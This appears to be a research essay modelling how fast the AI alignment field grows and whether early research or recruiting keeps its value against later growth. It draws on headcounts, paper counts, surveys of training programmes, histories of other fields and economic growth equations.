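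The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, disputed this in the comments, naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million right away. The reply was that such groups may be looking for other funders, or waiting for Coefficient Giving to get to them, or able to use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. This last reason matters most for growth, because it means funders could turn money into work sooner if they accepted lower returns. Funders can also move money sooner by investigating each grant less thoroughly, and Hazell, in another comment, thinks they already demand less rigour than they did a year ago.

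More funding also may not mean more researchers. Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit and university salaries, and when it hires an alignment researcher from another group, that group loses one. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS Research concluded that the field lacks senior people to supervise newcomers, which limits how quickly money can add trained staff.

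To allow for what money buys besides people, one can treat useful work as depending on both staff and computing power, and weight their growth rates:

g = a × g(staff) + (1 − a) × g(computing)

Here a is the percentage by which output rises when staff increase by 1% and computing power stays the same. If a is 0.75, staff grow by 40% a year and computing power triples every year, useful work grows by about 70% a year. With a at 0.9, it grows by about 51%. Nobody has measured a for alignment, and it will fall if AI systems take over more of the research. For work led by people, though, growth in staff probably still matters most.

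### What is left of the month

The next table puts the measured rates into the formulas for the surviving fraction and the share of total effort.

| Measure | Growth per year | Left of a month after 2 years | After 5 years | Month's share of the total, 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, using the 2025 list for both years | 17% | 22 days | 14 days | 0.95% | 0.59% |
| Technical staff, fitted curve | 21% | 21 days | 12 days | 1.1% | 0.61% |
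| All staff, 2022 count to 2025 count | 40% | 15 days | 5.6 days | 1.4% | 0.52% |
| Papers linked to safety organisations | 63% | 12 days | 2.7 days | 1.5% | 0.36% |
| All safety papers | 109% | 7 days | 18 hours | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Grants, 2025 to 2026 | 230% | 2.8 days | 1.9 hours | 0.91% | 0.03% |

Human alignment work is probably growing by 20–70% a year. The low end roughly matches headcount growth for technical staff. The high end allows for faster growth in companies and universities, and for some of the new money turning into work. After five years of growth, a one-month speed-up early on would shrink to 12 days at the low end and about two days at the high end. The last two rows are useful mainly as a warning, because papers and grants have both grown much faster than the work behind them.

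If the deadline is two years away, the choice of measure has little effect on the month's share of total effort, which is between 0.9% and 1.5% in every row. This is partly because the formula assumes that each rate has always applied, which implies that a fast-growing field has done little work so far. If the field has instead grown by 21% a year until today, the share is 1.1% if that rate continues, 0.95% if it rises to 70%, and still about 0.6% if it rises to 230%.

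## What happens if early work brings in later researchers and money?

The surviving fractions so far are based on the assumption that the field would grow just as fast without any particular month of early work. But people often join a field because they read a paper or took a course, and donors often give because earlier grants went well. When early work brings in people or money that would otherwise have come later or not at all, it is *seeding* the field, and it deserves part of the credit for what the newcomers do.

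### How one hour could become a hundred

In the 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord suggests that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. This relies on recruits who recruit others. Wage applies the same idea to a single career in *The haste consideration*. A dedicated person can probably persuade someone equally capable to join within two years, and the recruit can then do everything the recruiter would have done in the rest of their career. So the next two years could matter as much as all the later ones combined. Wage assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing for the cause.

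An early hour of work leads to more later hours if its effect has longer to grow. When Ord wrote, surveyed experts thought human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away, and over that period growth of only 14–20% a year turns one hour into a hundred. If human-level AI is five years away, growth of 21% a year turns one hour into 2.6. Even if the field doubles every year, one hour takes almost seven years to become a hundred.

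Wage's argument also depends on how much time is left. Suppose one person spends two years recruiting and then does research alongside the recruit, while another person does research the whole time. Recruiting produces more research only if the deadline is more than four years away.

Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for a movement that eventually levels off. If recruiting makes the whole growth curve happen earlier but doesn't change the final size, then:

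extra work = (final size − current size) × time gained

Suppose the movement in the earlier example, which has 10,000 people and gains ten a day, levels off at 100,000. Being one day ahead gives it 90,000 extra person-days, or about 250 years of work. Ten recruits put it a day ahead, so each adds about 25 years. That figure depends heavily on the movement's final size. Each recruit adds 2.5 years if the movement stops at 20,000 people, and 2,500 years if it reaches ten million.

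If a deadline comes before the movement levels off, the formula uses the movement's size at the deadline instead of its final size. If the same movement keeps growing at its current percentage rate, it will have about 62,000 people in five years. With a deadline at that point, each recruit is worth about 14 years of work, including the recruit's own five.

Research can also help start a field. Ord thought most early research on specific risks was premature, but made an exception for work that gives the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. Some early research also helps with fundraising, because people lose interest in a movement that stays abstract for too long. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought a lack of credible research was holding back interest in existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term future. So researchers should probably choose work that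 clearly shows progress is possible, even if other work would help more in the short term.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt tests how much seeding matters by comparing a model without it to one in which it is very strong. He uses both models to compare the value of extra work on two versions of the AI safety problem. Human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 in the *soon* version, and in the 50 years after that in the *later* version. The value of a little extra work on either version is the probability p that the field will face that version, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it.

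The *direct-value model* assumes that extra work leaves all other work unchanged. Under logarithmic returns, its chance of solving the problem is then proportional to 1/r, where r is total effort by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt also includes a factor n for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, since people can see more clearly what will help with a problem that is close. This gives:

value = p × n / r

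The *growth model* assumes that the work done so far drives all of the field's growth. If someone adds 1% to that work, total effort will still be 1% higher at the deadline than it would otherwise have been. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase helps by the same amount whenever the deadline comes. So all that matters is how large a percentage the extra work adds today, which is proportional to 1/h, where h is past effort:

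value = p / h

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

| Quantity | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (p), soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work (n), soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline (r), later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
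| Past effort (h), later ÷ soon | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at the soon version is about three times as valuable as work aimed at the later version. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at the later version is about 1.5 times as valuable. The growth model reverses the result because it counts the people early work attracts, and the later version has many more years to attract them.

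These results are very uncertain. Combining the most extreme estimates gives results from 0.12 to 153 in the direct-value model and from 0.17 to 17 in the growth model. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Cotton-Barratt concluded that both kinds of work had broadly similar value, with weak reasons to do more for the soon version.

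The probabilities have changed most since then. Some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, well before the soon period ends in 2035. If the two versions are now equally likely and the other medians still hold, work aimed at the soon version is 15 times as valuable in the direct-value model and three times as valuable in the growth model.

### Why full seeding cancels washing out

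The same two models can show what happens to an early month. Leave aside p and n, which have nothing to do with growth. Without seeding, the month is worth 1/r per unit of work, and with full seeding it is worth 1/h. If the field has always grown at rate g, past effort h is E/g, and total effort r is (E/g) × e^(gT). Therefore:

r / h = e^(gT)

Full seeding multiplies the value of early work by e^(gT), and washing out multiplies it by e^(−gT), so the two effects cancel exactly, regardless of the growth rate or how far away the deadline is.

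For example, a field of 100 people that has always grown by 21% a year has done about 525 researcher-years of work. An extra month of its effort adds 8.3 researcher-years, or 1.6%. Five years later, without seeding, that month makes up only 0.61% of total effort. With full seeding, the total is still 1.6% higher, and the field is still a full month ahead. That 1.6% is by then about 22 researcher-years, 13 of them done by newcomers. If each doubling of total effort cuts risk by 5 percentage points, the extra month cuts risk by 0.115 points with full seeding and 0.04 without it.

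In a field that doubles every year, the same 8.3 researcher-years lead to about 267 researcher-years after five years, and newcomers do 97% of that work. So in a fast-growing field, nearly all the lasting value of an early month can come from its effect on who joins later.

### When only some growth comes from earlier work

Real fields probably lie somewhere between no seeding and full seeding. A small extension of Cotton-Barratt's growth model covers the cases in between. Let the *feedback strength*, s, be the fraction of the field's growth that comes from work already done, from 0 (no seeding) to 1 (full seeding).

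An early addition to the field's work then grows at a rate of s × g, because only that part of growth responds to how much work the field has done. Total effort grows at the full rate g. The addition therefore shrinks relative to the total at the difference between the two rates:

relative lead after T years = relative lead today × e^(−(1−s)gT)

With s = 0, this is the earlier formula for washing out. With s = 1, the lead never shrinks. As long as growth is steady, e^(−(1−s)gT) is also the surviving fraction of an early month. The half-life of the lead is:

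half-life = ln 2 / ((1 − s) × g)

| Growth per year | Half-life, s = 0 | Half-life, s = 0.5 | Half-life, s = 0.8 | Left of a month after 5 years, s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.6 years | 7.3 years | 18 years | 12 days | 19 days | 25 days |
| 70% | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 6.5 years | 2 days | 8 days | 18 days |
| 150% | 9 months | 1.5 years | 3.8 years | 7.5 hours | 3 days | 12 days |

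With a feedback strength of 0.5, a lead has a half-life of about seven years if the field grows 21% a year, but only a year and a half if it grows 150% a year. A month gained early keeps much of its value for any deadline in the next few years at 21% growth, even if the early work attracts no later researchers or money, but keeps very little at 150% unless that effect is strong.

Increases in s matter most near the top of the range. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the half-life, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, so someone who is unsure about s can't just use the middle value. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the field grows by 150% a year. After five years, the expected surviving speed-up is about half the original, or 15 days, whereas setting s to 0.5 gives three days.

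The model can also help interpret guesses about how fields develop. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that commissioned cost-effectiveness models of field-building programmes in 2023, suggested that mechanistic interpretability might have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. (This research tries to work out how AI models compute their answers.) If the subfield grows by 20% a year, 20% more researchers is a full year's lead, so the whole head start remains. If the subfield doubles every year, the same 20% is a lead of only about three months, so most of the head start is gone. The same guess can therefore imply very strong or fairly weak seeding, depending on the growth rate.

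The feedback strength is also an average over different kinds of work. A good introductory course may bring in dozens of people, while a technical result that only a few specialists read may bring in nobody. Someone deciding whether to do a specific piece of work needs to know how many people it would attract, which may be far above or below the average.

### Recruits who would have come anyway

Many people who seem to join because of early work would have joined without it. If early work appears to bring in 80% of newcomers, but half of that 80% would have joined anyway, s is 0.4 rather than 0.8. At 21% growth, this lowers the half-life from 18 years to six.

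According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 training programmes, a job placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the role. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, only a quarter of placements add to the field.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies a discount of this kind to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now work full time on AI safety. If its courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours estimates that this still equals nearly 100 careers. That is a lot for a staff of seven, but only a tenth of the undiscounted number.

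Recruits who would have joined later anyway still add something. Someone from MATS replied to the review that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. With a deadline five years away, a recruit who arrives a year early adds one year of work, while someone who would never have joined adds five. If the deadline is only a year away, both add one year, so it hardly matters whether a programme recruits people who would never have joined or only speeds up those who would.

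### A limited pool of people and places

Feedback also weakens as a field runs out of people to recruit. *Movement building and investing to give later* includes a model in which a movement can win over only a fixed number of susceptible people, and it expresses doubt that real movements grow in proportion to their size. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* raises a similar objection to Wage's argument. The effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, grew by more than 50% a year around 2010 but only about 10% by 2018–2020. The post argues that early recruiters mostly helped the movement reach its full size sooner. Individual recruiters also run out of prospects, because close friends are much easier to persuade than friends of friends.

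In a field that levels off, an early lead can stay the same length in months while shrinking as a share of total effort. Take the earlier example of a field that starts with 100 people, doubles every year until it has 800, and then stays at that size. Suppose seeding is at full strength until growth stops. A one-month lead gained early is then still one month when the field levels off, which at 800 people is 67 researcher-years. That is 2.4% of total effort after five years but only 1% after ten. The share falls because extra work attracts nobody once the pool is empty, so s is zero and the lead stays at 67 researcher-years while total effort keeps growing.

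Alignment may run out of places for new researchers before it runs out of people to fill them. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships this year, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. New researchers also need supervisors, and MATS Research found that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers.

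Early work that attracts one more applicant adds little to the field, because someone else is probably waiting for the same place. A senior researcher can train several newcomers a year, so early work that produced one may add a lot. Early researchers have had the most time to become senior, so even early projects with few readers may have helped the field grow by training the people who worked on them.

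### Less useful or slower recruits

The model counts useful work, so recruits who contribute less than the average researcher add less feedback. Rapid growth can make this worse. Ord warned that it might change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements spend more time on communication and coordination, so doubling their size may do much less than double their value.

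Recruiting can leave a field smaller in the long run than it would otherwise have been. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a movement of 10,000 people is on course to reach a million. A controversial campaign brings in 300 people but permanently puts off 1% of potential supporters. The campaign puts the movement a month ahead, but leaves it with 10,000 fewer people once it levels off. Over the next 20 years, this loses more than twice as much work as the campaign gained. The loss is much smaller if a deadline comes before the movement levels off.

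Growth doesn't always reduce productivity, though. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) compared the number of new papers each year with the number of new authors in six fields. They estimated that when the number of new authors doubles, the number of new papers rises by about 72% in research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, and by about 150% in research on carbon nanotubes. Nanotube research therefore produces more papers per new author as the field grows, although these counts don't measure the papers' quality.

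New researchers take time to train. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that new authors in the six fields typically needed 1.4 to 5 years before they could pass the ideas on. If alignment recruits need two years to become useful, seeding can't help with a deadline two years away, and an early month shrinks to 21 days at 21% growth or 11 days at 70%, the same as without seeding. Some fields avoid most of this delay. Many of the first nanotube researchers, for example, had already worked on similar forms of carbon. Experienced machine-learning researchers who move into alignment may also need little training, and a reply under *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work within a year.

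Several modest corrections can together remove most of the benefit of seeding. The next table adds them one at a time, using made-up numbers.

| Assumption | s | Half-life at 21% growth | Left of a month after 5 years at 21% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early work attracts 80% of newcomers | 0.80 | 18 years | 25 days | 18 days |
| Half of these would have come anyway | 0.40 | 6.1 years | 17 days | 6 days |
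| A quarter of the rest take places that others would have filled | 0.30 | 5.2 years | 16 days | 5 days |
| Newcomers do 75% as much useful work as average | 0.23 | 4.7 years | 15 days | 4 days |

Without seeding, 12 days would be left at 21% growth and two days at 70%. After these corrections, seeding adds only two or three days in either case, although at 70% that roughly doubles the number of days left.

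### Growth caused by outside events

Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes that the people already in a field drive its growth. Cotton-Barratt notes that enlarging the field today could have a much smaller long-term effect if a new technology, a political event or a related movement brings people in instead.

The fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied include examples of both kinds of growth. Research on H5N1 bird flu began in earnest after the first human cases appeared in Hong Kong in 1997. The best fit for this field was a fixed supply of about 140 potential recruits a year, however large the field had become. Prion research, which public scares over mad cow disease helped promote, fitted the same pattern, with about 470 a year.

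Quantum computing, by contrast, grew very slowly for more than twenty years and then began growing quickly in the mid-1990s. By then, researchers had found algorithms that would let a quantum computer do certain tasks much faster than an ordinary one, and had begun to demonstrate the technology in experiments. A few results from inside the field seem to have brought in many of the later researchers.

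Funding can also grow for reasons that have little to do with early research. The pledge by Anthropic's founders tripled in value within months because the company's valuation rose, and an extra month of alignment research in 2020 would hardly have affected that valuation. But the extra month might have changed how much of the money goes to alignment if it had helped persuade the founders that the problem was serious or that researchers could make progress on it.

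The effects of outside events and early work can also depend on each other, so dividing the credit between them is misleading. Suppose the release of a powerful chatbot makes a thousand people want to work on alignment, but the field has room to train only a hundred. The chatbot caused all of their interest, but if earlier work had given the field 10% more mentors, it could have trained 110 of them. Growth would then have responded fully to the extra work, meaning s is 1. If the field had had room for everyone, a few more mentors would have made no difference, and s would have been close to zero. Estimating s therefore requires estimating how many more people would have joined if the field had done slightly more work beforehand, which can't be learned by asking newcomers what first interested them.

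## Did early alignment work cause the field's later growth?

Nobody can observe how large the field would be today with slightly less early work, so the evidence on how much that work contributed to later growth is indirect. It comes from data on who publishes in the field, researchers' accounts of their own careers, the outcomes of training programmes, and the growth of other fields.

### Who writes the papers?

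Most of the growth in safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences seems to have come from outside the established field. The project that counted the papers looked for links to that field by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked every match. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the project could retrieve.

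Papers without a link to the established field rose from four to 804, accounting for 85% of the increase. If the established field had hired, trained or funded most of the newcomers, more of their papers should mention it.

But early alignment work can strongly influence a paper that doesn't name any safety organisation. A student might take up the subject after reading a safety researcher's book, or because a professor teaches it, and then publish with only a university affiliation. The project counts that student as an outsider. Its search also misses some links, so its total of about 600 linked papers is a minimum.

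A link doesn't prove influence either. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, but some of the researchers would probably have done the same work with other funding.

The project suggests checking citations as a next step, which could help settle whether early work caused the growth. If the 804 papers heavily cite work from safety organisations, early work probably influenced many of their authors. Even then, some authors will have chosen their topic first and found the earlier work afterwards.

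### What researchers say brought them in

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them working on or interested in protecting humanity's long-term future, including from AI. It asked how much each of 34 influences had increased the good they expected to do. Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit, books and other writings 20–30%, and local groups and online forums 10–20%. On a separate question, where they could also credit individuals they had talked to, they gave organisations about 40%, individuals 30%, writings 15% and groups 10%.

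Early writing on AI risk did well given its low cost. The works of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), ranked alongside whole organisations.

A second survey, in 2023, asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving reports that 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (20%). Yudkowsky's writing got 11%. Only 2% named MATS, which was then quite new.

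These figures probably overstate the influence of early work on the field as a whole. The funder was asking about its own grants, and it found some respondents through the programmes it wanted to assess. The 2020 survey was by invitation and covered mainly success stories. People who came to alignment through an ordinary machine-learning job had little chance of being in either sample, and the conference data suggest there are now many of them. The answers are also old, mostly describing influences from 2015 to 2018 in the first survey and from 2020 to 2022 in the second.

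People who name an influence may also have joined the field without it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14 and found the online rationalist community through it. Nanda then went to a summer camp, joined a student group, had a call with 80,000 Hours and did three internships before taking a job at Anthropic. Nanda had expected to go into finance. If any one of these influences had been missing, the others might have been enough, but with none of them Nanda might well be a trader. Early work as a whole can therefore matter a great deal even if doing a little less of it would have changed almost nothing. In that case, the feedback strength is low.

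Some people influenced by early alignment work later help the field grow. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. In 2022 he began safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports people at an early stage, and in 2023 he joined MATS. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and now employs other researchers. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Bergal chose these stories to illustrate the benefits of such programmes, so they show that long chains of influence happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

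The Long-Term Future Fund believes that many people now working on existential risk got their start in good part because of the fund. It invites readers to think of junior researchers they respect and search for their names together with the fund's. These searches would turn up many matches even if the grants had changed nothing, as long as most of the promising newcomers apply to the fund, and more than two thirds of a typical MATS cohort do. Looking up the applicants the fund rejected would be more informative.

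### Training programmes without comparison groups

Training programmes could easily compare participants with people who didn't take part, because they reject most applicants and keep those applicants' scores and contact details. Yet *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, found that none of the 17 programmes it reviewed had published such a comparison.

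The figures they do publish are hard to interpret. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS cohorts answered a survey (a 46% response rate). 78% were doing alignment research, and the same percentage said that work they had published would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. But 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and people that keen might have found another way into the field. MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might otherwise have done, allowing several answers. About a quarter said independent alignment research, and about a fifth said a technology job unrelated to alignment.

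High placement rates among fellowship alumni don't settle whether early alignment work caused the field's growth, because we don't know how many alumni would work in AI safety anyway. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports preliminary results showing that around 80% of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships still work in AI safety. A 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni also found that most worked at safety organisations, but MATS treats its results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

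BlueDot's 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, 123 did. By comparing people's original career plans with what they went on to do, the organisers estimated that about 20 of the 105 newcomers would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already hoped to join, and the course helped them do so sooner. The course cost £440 per student, or only about £7,500 for each person it added to the field.

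Those 20 people are 6% of everyone the course accepted. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, similarly estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Both estimates rely heavily on participants' reports about themselves.

Thomas-Walters proposes a better test, comparing applicants who only just got into a programme with those who only just missed out to see who is working on AI safety eighteen months later. Selection near the cut-off is close to random. A senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues, then rated them again later, had at first rated one of the two who turned out strongest "below average". The largest programmes have enough applicants for such a study. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 600 reached the final stage for 120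 places.

In the comments, the director of MATS objected to a related proposal to choose some participants by lottery. He argued that weaker cohorts would waste scarce mentors' time and that results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. A study of past applicants avoids most of these problems. A more serious objection came from someone who selects participants for another programme and expects the best three in a group of fifteen to achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants at the cut-off gives little information about those three.

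Rejected applicants may also join a different programme. If every finalist whom MATS turned down went to a rival, the study would show no effect from MATS, even if the programmes together had doubled the size of the field. No study of applicants can show whether an employer would otherwise have found someone just as good.

### Growth from outside

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Conference papers usually appear some months after the research begins, so ChatGPT's effect on them should be most visible in 2024. The number of safety papers made its largest percentage jump that year, to more than three and a half times the 2023 number. But the number of technical staff on the 2025 headcount list grew more slowly after 2022 than in the two years before. ChatGPT therefore seems to have mattered most for people in universities and companies, who could start working on safety without changing employer.

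The papers' topics also suggest commercial demand. More than half of the papers are about training models to behave as intended, making them withstand attacks, attacking them to find weaknesses, or building safeguards, all of which anyone selling a chatbot needs. Only about 3% are about AI control, deception by models, or agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how rational agents behave), which have less obvious commercial value. That share may be low partly because researchers also publish much of this work outside the big conferences.

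Governments had their own reasons to act. According to one sceptic of the AI safety movement, Australia's public statements when it was considering an AI safety institute mostly stressed deepfake pornography and threats to jobs. The sceptic concluded that Australia might have acted without any pressure from advocates. A defender of the movement replied that it had given such institutes more and better staff. They may both be right, since public alarm can lead a government to set up an institute while the existing field supplies people who know how to run it.

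The same sceptic pointed out that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI a familiar idea long before the safety movement. But those films were decades old by 2019, when the three conferences accepted only nine safety papers, so familiarity clearly wasn't enough to create a research field. Impressive AI systems, early researchers or both must have made the difference.

ChatGPT may itself have been partly a result of early work on AI risk. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of early efforts to get people to work on AI risk. If so, those efforts caused some of the later growth in alignment research by speeding up AI, which also brought the deadline closer. The reader thought the efforts had probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that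 they hadn't sped up AI enough to lose much useful time, and that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks "more blindly".

### Would interpretability have come anyway?

People have debated the same question about one subfield, interpretability. In a 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic argued that AI companies would have done interpretability research anyway, because customers don't want a black box.

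A defender first answered that interpretability works. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send it messages failed. Another reader objected that a useful line of research might still have started at the same time without the safety movement.

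The defender then compared companies, arguing that if customer demand were the main cause, companies with similar customers should do similar amounts of interpretability research. A quick count of citations instead put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else. The defender compared these counts with an independent rating of the companies' safety practices to suggest that concern about safety drives the research. This is weak evidence for the movement's influence because the comparison covers only a few companies, the search missed some of Anthropic's papers, and companies that do more research overall would also do more interpretability research.

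The field's history gives better support for starting early. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", more or less founded the subject, and later co-founded Anthropic. He was already meeting people worried about AI risk in 2015, when he attended an effective altruism conference where it was the main topic. At Anthropic he mentored Nanda, who says he was almost certain to stay in AI safety after that. Jesse Hoogland, who works on a newer branch called developmental interpretability, thinks MATS brought it forward by more than a year, though something like it would probably have appeared anyway.

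Researchers with no connection to the safety movement have also long wanted to explain what AI models do. The conference project's count of interpretability papers omits much of that work because it classifies explainable AI separately from safety. Without the movement, a field that explains individual decisions, such as why a model refused someone a loan, would probably still exist, but it might have taken longer to look for hidden aims in models.

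So the movement probably made mechanistic interpretability start earlier, perhaps by a year or more. It is much less clear that interpretability is growing faster today as a result. The head start will fade if companies now hire only as many interpretability researchers as they would have after a later start, but part of it will last if they hire more because tools, results and experienced mentors already exist.

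### How other fields grew

In a review for Open Philanthropy, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at several attempts by funders to build research fields. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, "often work". This can't be read as a success rate, because he looked for cases partly in collections of philanthropic successes, preferred those that resembled AI safety and had good sources, and studied only bioethics in much depth.

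Bioethics began in the 1960s, when heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that American doctors' organisations didn't want to deal with. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, funders spent $10–20 million on institutes and training. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. European doctors faced the same new technologies but kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. New technology alone was therefore not enough to create a powerful field. Muehlhauser thinks American bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but says it is hard to know.

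The conservative legal movement in the United States offers a closer comparison, because two parts of it faced much the same political conditions. One part, law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, spread quickly after the legal scholar Henry Manne began running seminars for professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. The other part, a first generation of conservative public-interest law firms, achieved little despite millions in donations. A second generation did far better after a critical report in 1980 persuaded funders to change their approach. The actions of people inside the movement seem to have mattered a lot.

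Environmentalism grew with much less direction. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave start-up money to nearly every new environmental organisation of the time, but supported very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day. The movement would probably have become large without the foundations.

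Neoliberal economics had both committed early supporters and help from outside events. A small group of scholars began developing its ideas in 1938 and had a programme ready when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited its rivals. Muehlhauser suspects that its biggest advantage was that its policies benefited businesses and rich people, who could pay to promote them. Alignment has only part of this advantage, because AI companies gain from models that follow instructions but gain less from research showing that they should slow down.

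Early work can also hold a field back. Supporters of cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, sought publicity before they had done much science and were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject. Those scientists then tried to keep them out of professional societies. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, similarly antagonized chemists. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful. If it did matter, some of the early work in these fields had a negative feedback strength.

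### How strong is the feedback?

A rough range for alignment can start from the conference papers. Linked papers account for about 15% of the growth and unlinked papers for about 85%. Let a be the fraction of the linked growth that earlier work caused, and b the same fraction for the unlinked growth. Then:

s = 0.15a + 0.85b

BlueDot's own estimate suggests that a is about 0.2. The 2023 survey suggests about 0.6, if everyone who named a funded programme came because of it. Either way, the linked papers add only 0.03 to 0.09 to s. The rest of s depends on b, which nobody has measured. s is below 0.1 if early books, teaching and results attracted none of the outsiders, and about 0.5 if they account for half of the outsiders' growth.

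For staff at dedicated safety organisations, *a* alone is a better estimate, at 0.2 to 0.6. A reasonable range for the whole field is therefore about 0.05 to 0.6.

| Feedback strength | Half-life of a lead at 21% growth | Left of a month after 5 years at 21% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8 years | 12 days | 2 days |
| 0.3 | 5.2 years | 16 days | 5 days |
| 0.6 | 9.1 years | 21 days | 11 days |

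This assumes that 10% more early work would have brought in 10% more of the people who joined because of it. The true increase could be smaller, as Nanda's many overlapping influences suggest. It is probably also smaller for research than for recruiting, since most of the credit in the 2020 survey went to organisations and personal contacts, and writings of every kind got 15–30%.

The range matters much more if the field grows fast. At 21% growth, an early month is worth less than twice as much after five years at the top of the range as at the bottom. At 70% growth, it is worth more than four times as much.

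## Does an early lead last when research builds on earlier research?

An early lead still shrinks in a standard economic equation that accounts for later research building on earlier results. Early work can help later researchers even if it attracts nobody to the field. For example, a good method from the first year might make everyone more productive from then on. Adding up researcher-years leaves out this benefit, but the equation includes it.

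### An equation for the production of ideas

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the equation because earlier models didn't fit the history of industrialised countries. Those models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, but countries had hired many more researchers without growing any faster. The equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant.

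The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers repeat each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, so twice as many researchers produce new knowledge twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they produce it only 41% faster.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new work. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains that past discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above zero, and make new ideas harder to find if φ is below zero. At φ = 1, each researcher's output doubles whenever knowledge doubles. People who expect early results to last because others build on them are in effect assuming that φ is high.

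### Why the lead still shrinks

If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating from today to the deadline gives:

A(T)^(1−φ) = A(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ) × δ × ∫L^λ dt

An early contribution raises the first term on the right, which never changes afterwards. The second term keeps growing as researchers do more work. If their number grows at rate n (the g of earlier sections), L^λ grows at rate λn, and in the long run so does the whole right-hand side. The starting knowledge therefore becomes an ever smaller part of the total:

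relative lead after T years = relative lead today × e^(−λnT)

This formula is exact if the field has always grown at rate n. It doesn't include φ, and when λ = 1 it reduces to the earlier formula for washing out.

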